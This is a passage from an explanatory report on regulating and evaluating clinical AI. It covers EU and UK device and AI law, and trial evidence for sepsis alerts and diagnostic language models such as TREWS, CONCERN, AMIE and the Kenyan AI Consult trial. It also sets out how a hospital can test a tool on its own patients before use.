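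The 2030 deadline limits the exemption for systems intended for public authorities. Many European hospitals are publicly run, but the amendment does not settle whether they all count as public authorities. The start date for emergency triage software is also unclear. A tool that is high-risk both as a device and under Annex III has two possible dates eight months apart, and the article that sets them does not give either priority, so a cautious manufacturer would prepare for the earlier one, December 2027.

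### The proposed revision of the device rules

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would revise the MDR, including Rule 11, and change how the AI Act applies to devices.

Lawyers disagree about how much the new Rule 11 would change. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) expects some software to move to lower classes, where a notified body would no longer be needed. Gleiss Lutz, another law firm, says the present wording leaves virtually no medical software in class I. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, by contrast, calls the change modest and expects almost all software to remain in class IIa or above. A Commission official quoted by RAPS said the aim was to match classes more closely to clinical risk. The disagreement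 may come from the drafting. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, an industry position paper, says "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation. These terms would determine whether a list of possible diagnoses still needs outside review.

The Commission's more radical proposal concerns the AI Act. Taylor Wessing reports that the Commission wants device law to become the main framework, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. Medical devices now fall under Section A, so they must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Almost none of the Act applies to Section B products, and any AI requirements for them have to come through the product law.

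Parliament had already tried something similar during the Omnibus negotiations, with a March 2026 amendment moving products from Section A to Section B (IPN, *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*). The final deal moved machinery but not medical devices. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), industrial AI won its exemption after sustained pressure from Germany.

On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted on the device proposal. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final version, so the proposal is not yet binding.

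### Duplication and protection

In a June statement, MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device manufacturers, argued that writing the AI requirements into device law would avoid overlapping obligations while keeping standards high. Ardic and Dinc (2026) explain in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* that the MDR already requires clinical evaluation, risk management, technical documentation and surveillance after sale, with further clinical follow-up where appropriate. A manufacturer of a sepsis alert would have to do much of the same work again for the AI Act.

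Manufacturers do not necessarily need separate paperwork for the AI Act and the MDR. The Act lets them build its requirements into their existing risk and quality systems, and Ardic and Dinc describe EU guidance that treats the two laws as complementary. Under the Omnibus, one notified body can check compliance with both during the device assessment, and the Commission can lift duties under the Act that device law already covers at an equivalent level. The MDR is much less detailed than the Act on whether training data represent the intended patients and on automatic logs.

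TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warned on the day of the committee vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members include notified bodies, which earn money from those checks, while MedTech Europe's members would save money without them. The warning still has merit because the two reforms would compound each other. High-risk status depends on needing a notified body, so a diagnostic tool that dropped to class I would lose both its outside review and its high-risk duties under the AI Act.

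Moving devices to Section B would also affect hospitals, because the article that contains their duties would no longer apply to devices. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit many of the provider's duties, but not that article. The machinery deal offers little reassurance, because the AI requirements that the Commission must carry over into machinery law cover design, quality systems, logs, monitoring and incident reporting, but not the duties of deployers such as hospitals. If lawmakers want a single law for devices, they should copy the hospital's duties into it.

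No manufacturer has yet had to meet the high-risk requirements for a device, so neither side can measure what they cost or prevent. Merging the manufacturer's paperwork seems sensible, but the case for lowering risk classes at the same time is weaker, particularly for software whose errors nobody notices quickly.

### Great Britain and Northern Ireland

The MDR took effect after Brexit, so Great Britain still uses its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives. Northern Ireland follows the MDR. The AI Act is not part of British law.

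Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, describe the British route to market as approval by an approved body, the equivalent of a notified body, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) designates. This applies from class IIa upwards. The older British rules have no equivalent of Rule 11, and software that neither allows direct diagnosis nor monitors vital processes is often class I, which the manufacturer certifies itself and registers with the MHRA. A chart-based model that only suggests possibilities could therefore reach a British hospital without the outside review it would need in the EU. Great Britain also accepts devices certified under the MDR, so a British hospital can choose a product with an EU certificate.

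The MHRA has long planned to move more software into higher classes, and Nash and colleagues report that it intends to set clearer standards for AI before and after sale. It considers a general-purpose language model without medical claims unlikely to be a medical device, but one that a developer adapts or markets for a medical purpose likely to be.

Since 2024 the MHRA has run the AI Airlock, a programme that tries out regulatory methods on real products. The first group included a Philips tool that uses a language model to draft the conclusions of radiology reports, and an AutoMedica system that answers clinical questions from guidelines. Participants worked on the problem of AI-invented content, how much explanation clinicians need and how to monitor products after sale. The programme informs future guidance but does not approve products, so a supplier's participation does not show that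 its product works.

In September 2025 the MHRA also set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on new rules, with recommendations planned for 2026. One of its questions is how to divide responsibility for safety between companies, hospitals and clinicians. Nash and colleagues explain that this needs an answer because manufacturers' instructions for radiology AI typically make the health professional responsible for every decision, and there is no established framework for errors made by the AI. Until the law changes, a hospital should not rely on any proposed division of responsibility, and a long-term contract should cover what happens if a tool moves to a higher class.

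A device certificate allows a company to sell a product, but other British laws can still limit how hospitals use it. The Lithuanian company Oxipit has an EU class IIb certificate for software that reports normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved. Nash and colleagues conclude that this use is currently illegal in the United Kingdom because the rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off each report.

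### What an NHS hospital must do

The National Health Service (NHS) fills part of the gap with its own requirements. The most important are two clinical safety standards that are mandatory in England. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the software. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer (a registered clinician trained in risk management), keep a hazard log and write a safety case.

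For a sepsis alert, the hospital's log might include a failed laboratory connection that leaves scores out of date, or so many false alerts that nurses learn to dismiss them. The officer would rate each hazard, record what the hospital will do about it and decide before launch whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For a language model that searches charts, the log would need to cover findings the model omits or invents. The hospital must review the safety case again after a significant update.

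Hospitals also use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a questionnaire for suppliers on clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability and usability. A tool that processes patient records on a large scale will normally need a data protection impact assessment. NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient documentation states that software using generative AI to summarise consultations is likely to be a medical device and needs at least class I status.

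These requirements make English hospitals consider their own wards before launch. The EU's AI Act will not require this of deployers in detail until 2028, and American hospitals do it largely by choice. The English requirements mainly concern hazards, so a hospital can complete a careful safety case for an alert that does no harm but has never helped a patient.

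## Evidence that a tool helps patients

A company selling a sepsis alert or a diagnostic model can claim that the tool is accurate, that clinicians who use it make better decisions, or that their patients do better. Each claim needs its own kind of study. Researchers can test accuracy on old records by comparing the tool's output with the right answer. To test decisions, they compare clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't. To test whether patients do better, they have to follow people treated with and without the tool and count deaths, complications or days in hospital.

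An accurate tool may not change treatment, and a change in treatment may not help the patient. A correct sepsis alert may appear after the doctor has ordered antibiotics. The doctor may also see it in time but dismiss it, or act on it at once for a patient whom earlier antibiotics cannot save.

Most published evidence is about the tools' accuracy. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency care, of which only three had measured effects on treatment or patients. The proportion is far smaller for language models. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of 4,609 studies, of which 19 were randomised trials using real-world data.

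Accuracy figures can also overstate a tool's performance. If the test records include actions clinicians took because they already suspected sepsis, such as giving antibiotics, a model can score well by detecting that suspicion. McKinney and colleagues therefore advise testers to use only the data available at the time of the decision. According to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), the original Epic sepsis model lost much of its apparent accuracy under that restriction.

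### TREWS

The best-known evidence that a sepsis alert saves lives comes from a 2022 study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins University researchers developed and Bayesian Health now sells. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study's design and results. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and prompted a clinician to confirm each alert. The researchers analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. These patients also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

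All 6,877 patients in the study had the alert, but clinicians responded faster for some than for others, and response time was not randomised. Clinicians probably confirm an alert sooner for a patient with a high fever and an obvious chest infection than for a frail patient whose breathlessness could have several causes. The frail patient may be more likely to die however quickly clinicians respond. A ward that is short-staffed overnight may also be slow both to answer alerts and to provide other care.

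An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis and 10% of them die, while another 1,000 have unclear symptoms and 20% of them die. Suppose also that a prompt response makes no difference to either group. If clinicians respond promptly to 800 of the obvious cases and 400 of the unclear ones, 160 of the 1,200 patients with a prompt response die (13.3%), compared with 140 of the 800 with a late one (17.5%). Prompt responses would appear to save about four lives per hundred patients, even though they had no effect.

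The TREWS analysis adjusted for differences between its groups, but only for those captured in the patient record. The comparison could also understate the benefit if clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients.

The study is also limited because it compares prompt with late responses to an alert, whereas a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know how patients fare with and without the alert. Doctors would have recognised many of these patients without one. These distinctions are easily lost in summaries. The 2026 commentary calls the study a "prospective multisite trial" that showed reduced mortality, and a sales presentation could do the same.

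### Alerts tested since

Taj and colleagues searched for studies up to 31 May 2026 in which a clinician received an AI tool's output during live care. They found nine, including TREWS. Six of the others show the range of designs and results:

| Tool and setting | Assigned at random? | Result with the tool, compared with without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert plus a message to the pharmacist; one US emergency department, 598 patients | Yes | Median time to antibiotics 2.3 hours, against 3.0; 24.1 days alive and out of hospital in the first 28, against 22.5 |
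| Sepsis alert on a shared screen; one Thai emergency department, 574 patients | Yes, by shift | 68.4% had antibiotics within an hour, against 60.1% with an older rule-based alert |
| Heart-tracing reader that warns of a high risk of death; Taiwan, 15,965 patients | Yes | 3.6% died within 90 days, against 4.3% |
| Heart-tracing reader that flags a weakly pumping heart; Taiwan, 13,631 patients | Yes | New diagnoses in 1.5%, against 1.1%; no difference in deaths at 30 days |
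| Deterioration score that remote nurses review; 19 US hospitals, 43,949 stays | No, staggered introduction | Risk of death within 30 days 16% lower after adjustment |
| Sepsis alert to nurses; two US emergency departments, 6,217 patients | No, before and after | Deaths from sepsis 1.9 points lower than a statistical model predicted without the alert |

The randomised sepsis trials in the table show faster treatment, but they were too small to provide much evidence about deaths. The two sepsis studies that reported lower mortality, TREWS and the before-and-after study, were not randomised. In a before-and-after comparison, the effects of other improvements made over the same period, such as better staffing or a hospital-wide sepsis campaign, can be mistaken for an effect of the alert. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions* (2026),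 a review of nursing research, gives an example in which mortality fell after a hospital introduced a tool, but a comparison with a control group produced an imprecise estimate compatible with no effect. The review also includes one randomised study in which sepsis monitoring reduced mortality and another that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes.

Another way to check such a claim is to see whether the tool changed treatment. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026), a Korean study, describes an alert that several hospitals introduced at different times. Among 8,336 admissions with sepsis, 6.66% of patients with the alert died in hospital, compared with 9.82% without it. But doctors stepped up antibiotics an average of 2.6 hours sooner with the alert, a difference that chance could easily explain. Since the alert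 did not clearly speed up treatment, something else may have lowered mortality.

Two larger randomised trials do show fewer deaths, although neither tested a machine-learning sepsis alert. The SCREEN trial, at five Saudi hospitals, used a simple rule based on a bedside score. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes its stepped-wedge design. The alert ran in 45 wards from the start, but staff could not see it. Every two months it became visible in five more wards, in random order, until all of them had it. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts. Patients with an alert were also more likely to have a blood lactate test and intravenous fluids, which is a plausible way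 for the alert to have reduced deaths.

Wards with a visible alert are mostly in the later months of the trial, which is a weakness of the design. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, through the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic, so its result depends on how well the analysis separated the effect of the alert from other changes during that period. A critic at Sensible Medicine objected that the published article emphasised the relative reduction and never discussed whether the absolute reduction was large enough to matter.

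CONCERN, an American early warning system, estimates a patient's risk from nurses' record-keeping. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on them and write notes more often, and the software detects this pattern. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, this makes nurses' instincts visible to the whole team. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomly assigned hospital units to use CONCERN or not, and analysed 60,893 admissions (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*). The adjusted risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN, and stays were 11.2% shorter. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, a difference of about one death per 250 patients.

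CONCERN is the strongest evidence that an alert based on the record can save lives. That evidence does not transfer to Epic's sepsis alert, which uses different data, looks for a different event and reaches staff differently. How staff respond probably matters as much as the score. In the before-and-after study of emergency departments, patients got antibiotics sooner only when the nurse acknowledged the alert and intended to notify a doctor immediately.

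### Whether doctors decide better with a language model

Early results were discouraging. In a 2024 trial that Taj and colleagues include, 50 American doctors worked through written cases. Half used the usual reference sources, and half used GPT-4 as well. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

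A trial of kidney cases had a better result. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, mostly French kidney specialists, completed 556 evaluations of difficult written cases. Participants in the AI group answered first, then saw a fixed set of suggestions from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. Their three leading diagnoses included the correct one in 57.5% of evaluations, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

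Accuracy in the AI group rose from 25.4% before the suggestions to 57.5% after them. The figure to quote is the difference of about 20 points between the randomised groups, not this 32-point rise, because the AI group started well below the control group's 37.2%. Participants who knew that help was coming may have put less effort into their first answer, or they may have been weaker at the task.

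The doctors were much better at resisting bad advice than at accepting good advice. When GPT-5 was wrong, they changed only one of their 69 right answers to a wrong one, but when it was right, they corrected only 85 of their 178 wrong answers. Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that how doctors take up suggestions may limit the benefit more than the model's accuracy does. They also point out that the control group had no other resources to consult. Both groups in the 2024 trial had such resources, which is closer to hospital practice and may be one reason for the smaller effect in that trial.

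*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AMIE, a Google system built on a Gemini model, using the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart conditions. Nine general cardiologists took part, and two of them assessed each patient, one with AMIE's help and one without. Three subspecialists then compared the assessments without knowing which was which. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones, and missing content in 17.8% and 37.4% respectively. Overall, they preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%, and called the rest a tie.

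The trial used the cases of real patients whose care was already over, so it measured the quality of written assessments rather than effects on the patients. It included only nine cardiologists. O'Sullivan and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the cases, which does not account for how differently another nine doctors might have used the tool. Some of the researchers work for Google.

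One of AMIE's mistakes shows that a tidy set of records can leave out important information. AMIE reported that one of two scans must be wrong because they gave different values for how well a patient's heart was pumping. Both were right, because the patient had received treatment between them, but AMIE had no access to the test dates. A cardiologist found the explanation by reading the chart.

### The Kenyan trial

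In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these language-model trials to follow patients. It took place at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, all in the private Penda Health network. Most patients there see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors in Kenya. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to use a tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it.

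AI Consult runs inside the electronic record and uses GPT-4o. As the officer fills in the record, the model checks the entries and shows green for no concerns, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones, with advice on diagnosis and treatment. Officers do not have to prompt it and can ignore it.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Pairs of family physicians, who also did not know the patient's group, judged each reported event.

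After exclusions, treatment had failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The raw odds ratio calculated from these counts is about 1.08, which suggests slightly more failures with the tool. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), and a value below 1 suggests fewer failures with the tool.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

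The two groups were not spread evenly across the clinics. Zimmerman had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. The trial randomly assigned 103 officers rather than individual patients, and apparently did not balance the groups within each clinic. If some clinics have sicker patients, or patients who are quicker to return, a group with more patients from those clinics would have more failures even if the tool had no effect.

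An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The tool prevents a fifth of failures in each clinic, yet looks worse overall because most of its patients come from Clinic B. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The same kind of distortion occurred in the TREWS example, with obvious and unclear cases in place of the clinics.

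Agweyu and colleagues estimated the effect of AI Consult with a statistical model that allows each clinic and each officer a different underlying failure rate, so the adjusted figure is a better guide than the unadjusted one. Their estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, which makes this agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

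Even so, the adjusted figure does not establish a benefit, because the interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Quoting "23% lower" without the interval would mislead a buyer, as would quoting only 2.2% against 2.0%. The trial rules out a large benefit or a large increase in treatment failure, but a modest benefit remains possible.

### Better notes, similar patients

Reviewers also rated 2,000 of the consultations from the written record. Officers with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. The software let officers copy its suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or in the treatment of high blood pressure.

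Officers often did not fully follow the advice, which may help explain the modest effect. The reviewers rated 91.8% of the model's outputs in 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. GPT-4o is well behind current models, and a newer one would probably give better advice, but that alone would not help when officers don't follow it.

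Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract but are more cautious in the body of the paper. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were admitted to hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could still nearly double the odds of death or hospital admission. The trial found no sign of danger, but it was too small to rule out rare harms. Sivanathan and colleagues report that a separate safety review of the clinics' tool found harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters.

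### What low event rates do to a trial

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Power depends more on the number of events than on the number of patients. The Kenyan trial analysed 9,347 patients but recorded only 196 treatment failures, and the patients without a failure provide little information about whether the tool prevents failure.

If AI Consult prevented a quarter of failures, groups of this size would be expected to have about 94 failures without it and 70 with it. Chance alone often moves counts like these by ten or more in either direction, and differences between officers add to the variation, so a trial of this size could easily miss the effect.

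Agweyu and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect. They calculated that about 9,000 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. They say the event rate was lower than expected, but the control group's rate was 2.0%, as they had assumed. Their assumption that a decision-support tool would halve treatment failure proved optimistic. On otherwise similar assumptions, detecting a reduction of a quarter would take roughly 40,000 patients. The researchers estimated that detecting an effect on hospital admissions and deaths, which are much rarer in primary care, would take more than 100,000, and they decided not to extend the trial.

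Such trials are easier to run in hospitals because more of the patients die or deteriorate. In the Taiwanese trial of heart tracings, about 4% of patients died within 90 days, and 15,965 patients were enough to detect a difference of 0.7 percentage points. Researchers can also choose a more frequent outcome, such as the time to antibiotics. McKinney and colleagues note that such an outcome is easier to attribute to the tool but matters less to patients than survival does.

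### How much hospital evidence there is for language models

There is very little evidence that language-model tools help hospital patients. The review by Taj and colleagues covers hospital medicine, emergency care and general clinics, and its only language-model trial is the 2024 study of 50 doctors and written cases. The review is incomplete (it leaves out CONCERN, for example), and it excluded preprints and stopped at the end of May 2026, so it may have missed trials on wards or in emergency departments. A hospital should ask the seller for any such trials.

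The emergency results that sellers are most likely to cite, such as Brodeur and colleagues' test of o1, come from past records. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a newer system whose developers tested it on more than 500 emergency cases and reported that it outperformed doctors on some of them. The system got each patient's history from discharge summaries, which a model at triage would not have because clinicians write them at the end of a stay, when they usually know what was wrong.

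Studies of live care have so far been narrower. AMIE interviewed 100 patients before urgent care appointments, but clinic staff had already established that none needed emergency care, and a doctor supervised each conversation and could stop it. Duke's randomised trial tested Scout, a tool that does not propose diagnoses.

The case for using a model that proposes diagnoses to hospital doctors currently rests on strong evidence of accuracy and on trials showing that doctors sometimes write better assessments with its help. This evidence may justify a controlled introduction in which the hospital measures the results, but it does not justify claiming that the tool will shorten stays or save lives.

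### Questions for a seller

1. **Which claim does the study support?** An AUC or a score on written cases is evidence of accuracy or of better decisions, not of benefit to patients.
2. **What did the researchers assign at random?** If they compared prompt with late responses, or this year with last year, ask what else differed.
3. **What did the comparison group have?** Beating doctors who had no reference sources is easier than beating usual care.
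4. **How many people had the outcome in each group?** CONCERN's result can be "35.6% lower risk" or "four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients", and a buyer needs both.
5. **How wide is the confidence interval, and how large an effect could the trial detect?** "No difference in harm" means little if only a handful of patients came to harm.
6. **Do the raw and adjusted results agree?** If not, the seller should be able to explain why, and show that the researchers planned the adjustment before they saw the data.
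7. **Did the trial test this version, with similar patients and a similar response?** A result that depended on nurses reviewing every alert does not apply to a hospital that will send the alerts straight to doctors.
8. **Who ran the study?** A developer's own trial can be sound, but an independent one at another hospital is worth more.

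## Testing a tool on the hospital's own patients before use

A tool that does well in every study its seller provides can still perform badly on a particular ward, so the hospital has to test it on its own patients. The work has seven steps: define the decision the tool should change, test the tool on past records, run a silent trial, choose the threshold, check subgroups, pilot the tool on a few wards, and decide whether to adopt it. Before starting, the team should write down which results would end the project, because people who have worked on a tool for months tend to excuse weak results.

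### Defining the decision

A senior clinician from the wards that would use the tool should lead this step, with a nurse manager and a data analyst. *AI as an intervention* recommends reasoning backwards from the patient outcome the tool should improve. For a sepsis alert, that outcome is survival, and the decision that affects it is usually when to start antibiotics. The team should state who will do what after an alert, and how quickly, because a goal such as "improve sepsis care" is too vague to test. If the plan is for a nurse to measure blood lactate and call a doctor within 30 minutes, the team can later check how often that happened.

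The team also has to choose a definition of sepsis, because the results depend on it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based hospital system, checked Epic's new model against three definitions on the same 198,494 hospital visits. The PPVs are for the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity.

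| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Medicare quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but its alerts were correct much less often than under Sepsis-3, mainly because fewer than half as many patients met the SEP-1 definition. A seller can make the model look better than it is under either definition by quoting the AUC from SEP-1 and the PPV from Sepsis-3.

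The project should stop here if nobody can name an action the alert would change, or if an audit shows that clinicians already take that action in time for almost every patient.

### Testing on past records

A hospital analyst should run the tool on stored records. For a sepsis tool, a clinician should also read a sample of charts to check that the computer has labelled the right patients as septic. This is the cheapest way to find out that a tool does not work. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly skip it, and the original Epic sepsis model is an example of what they can miss.

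Epic released that model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company's documentation gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospital stays, in 6.6% of which the patient had sepsis. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list the results: an AUC of 0.63 and, at a threshold score of 6, a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 12%. With prevalence rounded to 7%, 1,000 admissions would look like this:

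| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 |

Staff would respond to 181 flagged patients to find 23 with sepsis, or about eight for each true case, and would receive no alert for two-thirds of the septic patients.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, saying the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. The threshold objection is weak, because a higher threshold would have removed some of the 158 false alarms but added to the 47 missed cases. Epic's point about tuning is fairer, but a hospital that switched the model on without tuning it would have had no reason to expect better results than Michigan's.

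Epic and the researchers also counted different patients as septic. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic was not wrong in its own analysis, but its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes alone and was too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Hospitals usually assign billing codes after discharge, so the codes are a poor guide to when the sepsis began.

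Later tests supported the Michigan result. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of the original model, covering about 923,000 hospital stays at 11 sites, and found an average AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals, so a hospital could not safely rely even on results from another hospital in the same network. Developers' figures are sometimes close to later results. Epic reported an AUC of 0.80 for its deterioration index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, and the pooled AUC was 0.79. For its end-of-life index, however, Epic reported 0.89, while outside researchers found 0.76.

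The analyst should recommend stopping if the AUC falls well below the developer's figure and neither tuning nor a data error explains the gap, or if every threshold either misses most cases or flags more patients than staff can see.

### Checking that the alert comes early enough

An alert adds little if clinicians already suspect sepsis. The original Epic model's scores were prone to reflecting that suspicion, because its inputs included antibiotics, which clinicians give when they suspect sepsis.

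The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of how the timing of scores affected a sepsis model's accuracy, on about 77,000 adults in hospital. With scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, with only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

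A separate study of five hospitals reached a similar conclusion. It found that the model seemed to predict sepsis "long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic replied that its model was the most accurate of the scoring systems in that study. Both statements can be true, because a score can rank patients better than older bedside checklists and still come too late to help.

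In the 2021 Michigan data, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, but only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis both triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment the alert could have brought forward.

A hospital can run this check itself by finding the time of the first order for a blood culture, a lactate test or antibiotics, discarding all later scores, and recalculating the tool's accuracy.

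Epic's new model does much better on this test. When Wong and colleagues tested how well it predicted the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, its AUC was between 0.80 and 0.90 at the four health systems, only slightly lower than for predicting the onset of sepsis. Among the patients it correctly flagged, the median warning before clinicians acted ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory Healthcare in Georgia to 7.1 hours at Michigan. At Oregon Health & Science University the median was 3.4 hours, but for a quarter of the correctly flagged patients there, the alert came essentially no earlier than the clinicians' own response.

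In their summary, the Mass General Brigham researchers report no significant loss of accuracy before clinicians recognised sepsis. For Sepsis-3, this holds when they cut the scores off at the first culture or antibiotic order, but the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they cut them off at the first lactate order. A hospital whose doctors order lactate early and often should therefore check that cut-off in particular.

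The Sepsis-3 definition counts patients as septic only if someone ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. If nobody recognised or treated a patient's sepsis, an alert for that patient counts as false, even though alerts could do the most good in these cases. No choice of cut-off corrects this error, but clinicians can estimate how often it occurs by reading the charts of a random sample of flagged patients who had no treatment for sepsis.

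The hospital should drop the tool if its accuracy falls close to chance once the later scores are removed, or if it usually gives staff less warning than they need to respond.

### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, the tool runs on live patients in its intended setting, but the staff treating them do not see its output. The hospital's IT department connects the tool, and analysts, who should come from outside the treating team, compare its scores with what happened to the patients.

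A silent trial can catch faults that tests on stored records miss. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts from kidney ultrasound images which infants will need surgery for a blockage. The model's AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, in a silent trial from August to December 2020, while doctors managed the infants as usual. The researchers traced the failure to differences in the infants' ages, which kidney the images showed and the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91.

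Faults in hospital alerts are likely to come from the data feed. Stored records already contain every blood result, but on a live ward a result may arrive an hour after the sample, or a monitor may send its readings to the wrong field. The analyst should check how many inputs are missing, and how old the others are, each time the tool calculates a score.

Mass General Brigham ran a thorough silent trial of Epic's new model before considering whether to use it. The hospital system trained the model on about 250,000 of its own past patient visits, then ran it silently from March to August 2024 without changing it. The researchers recalculated its accuracy every week and found no decline.

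The trial should come before the alert goes live because visible alerts change the data. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the Sepsis-3 definition, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, since their hospitals were already using the alerts and could not switch them off for a test. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new model went live, which makes a large effect less likely.

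The trial should last until it includes enough sepsis cases. If 3% of admissions involve sepsis, a hospital needs about 3,300 admissions to collect 100 cases. Even then, a measured sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

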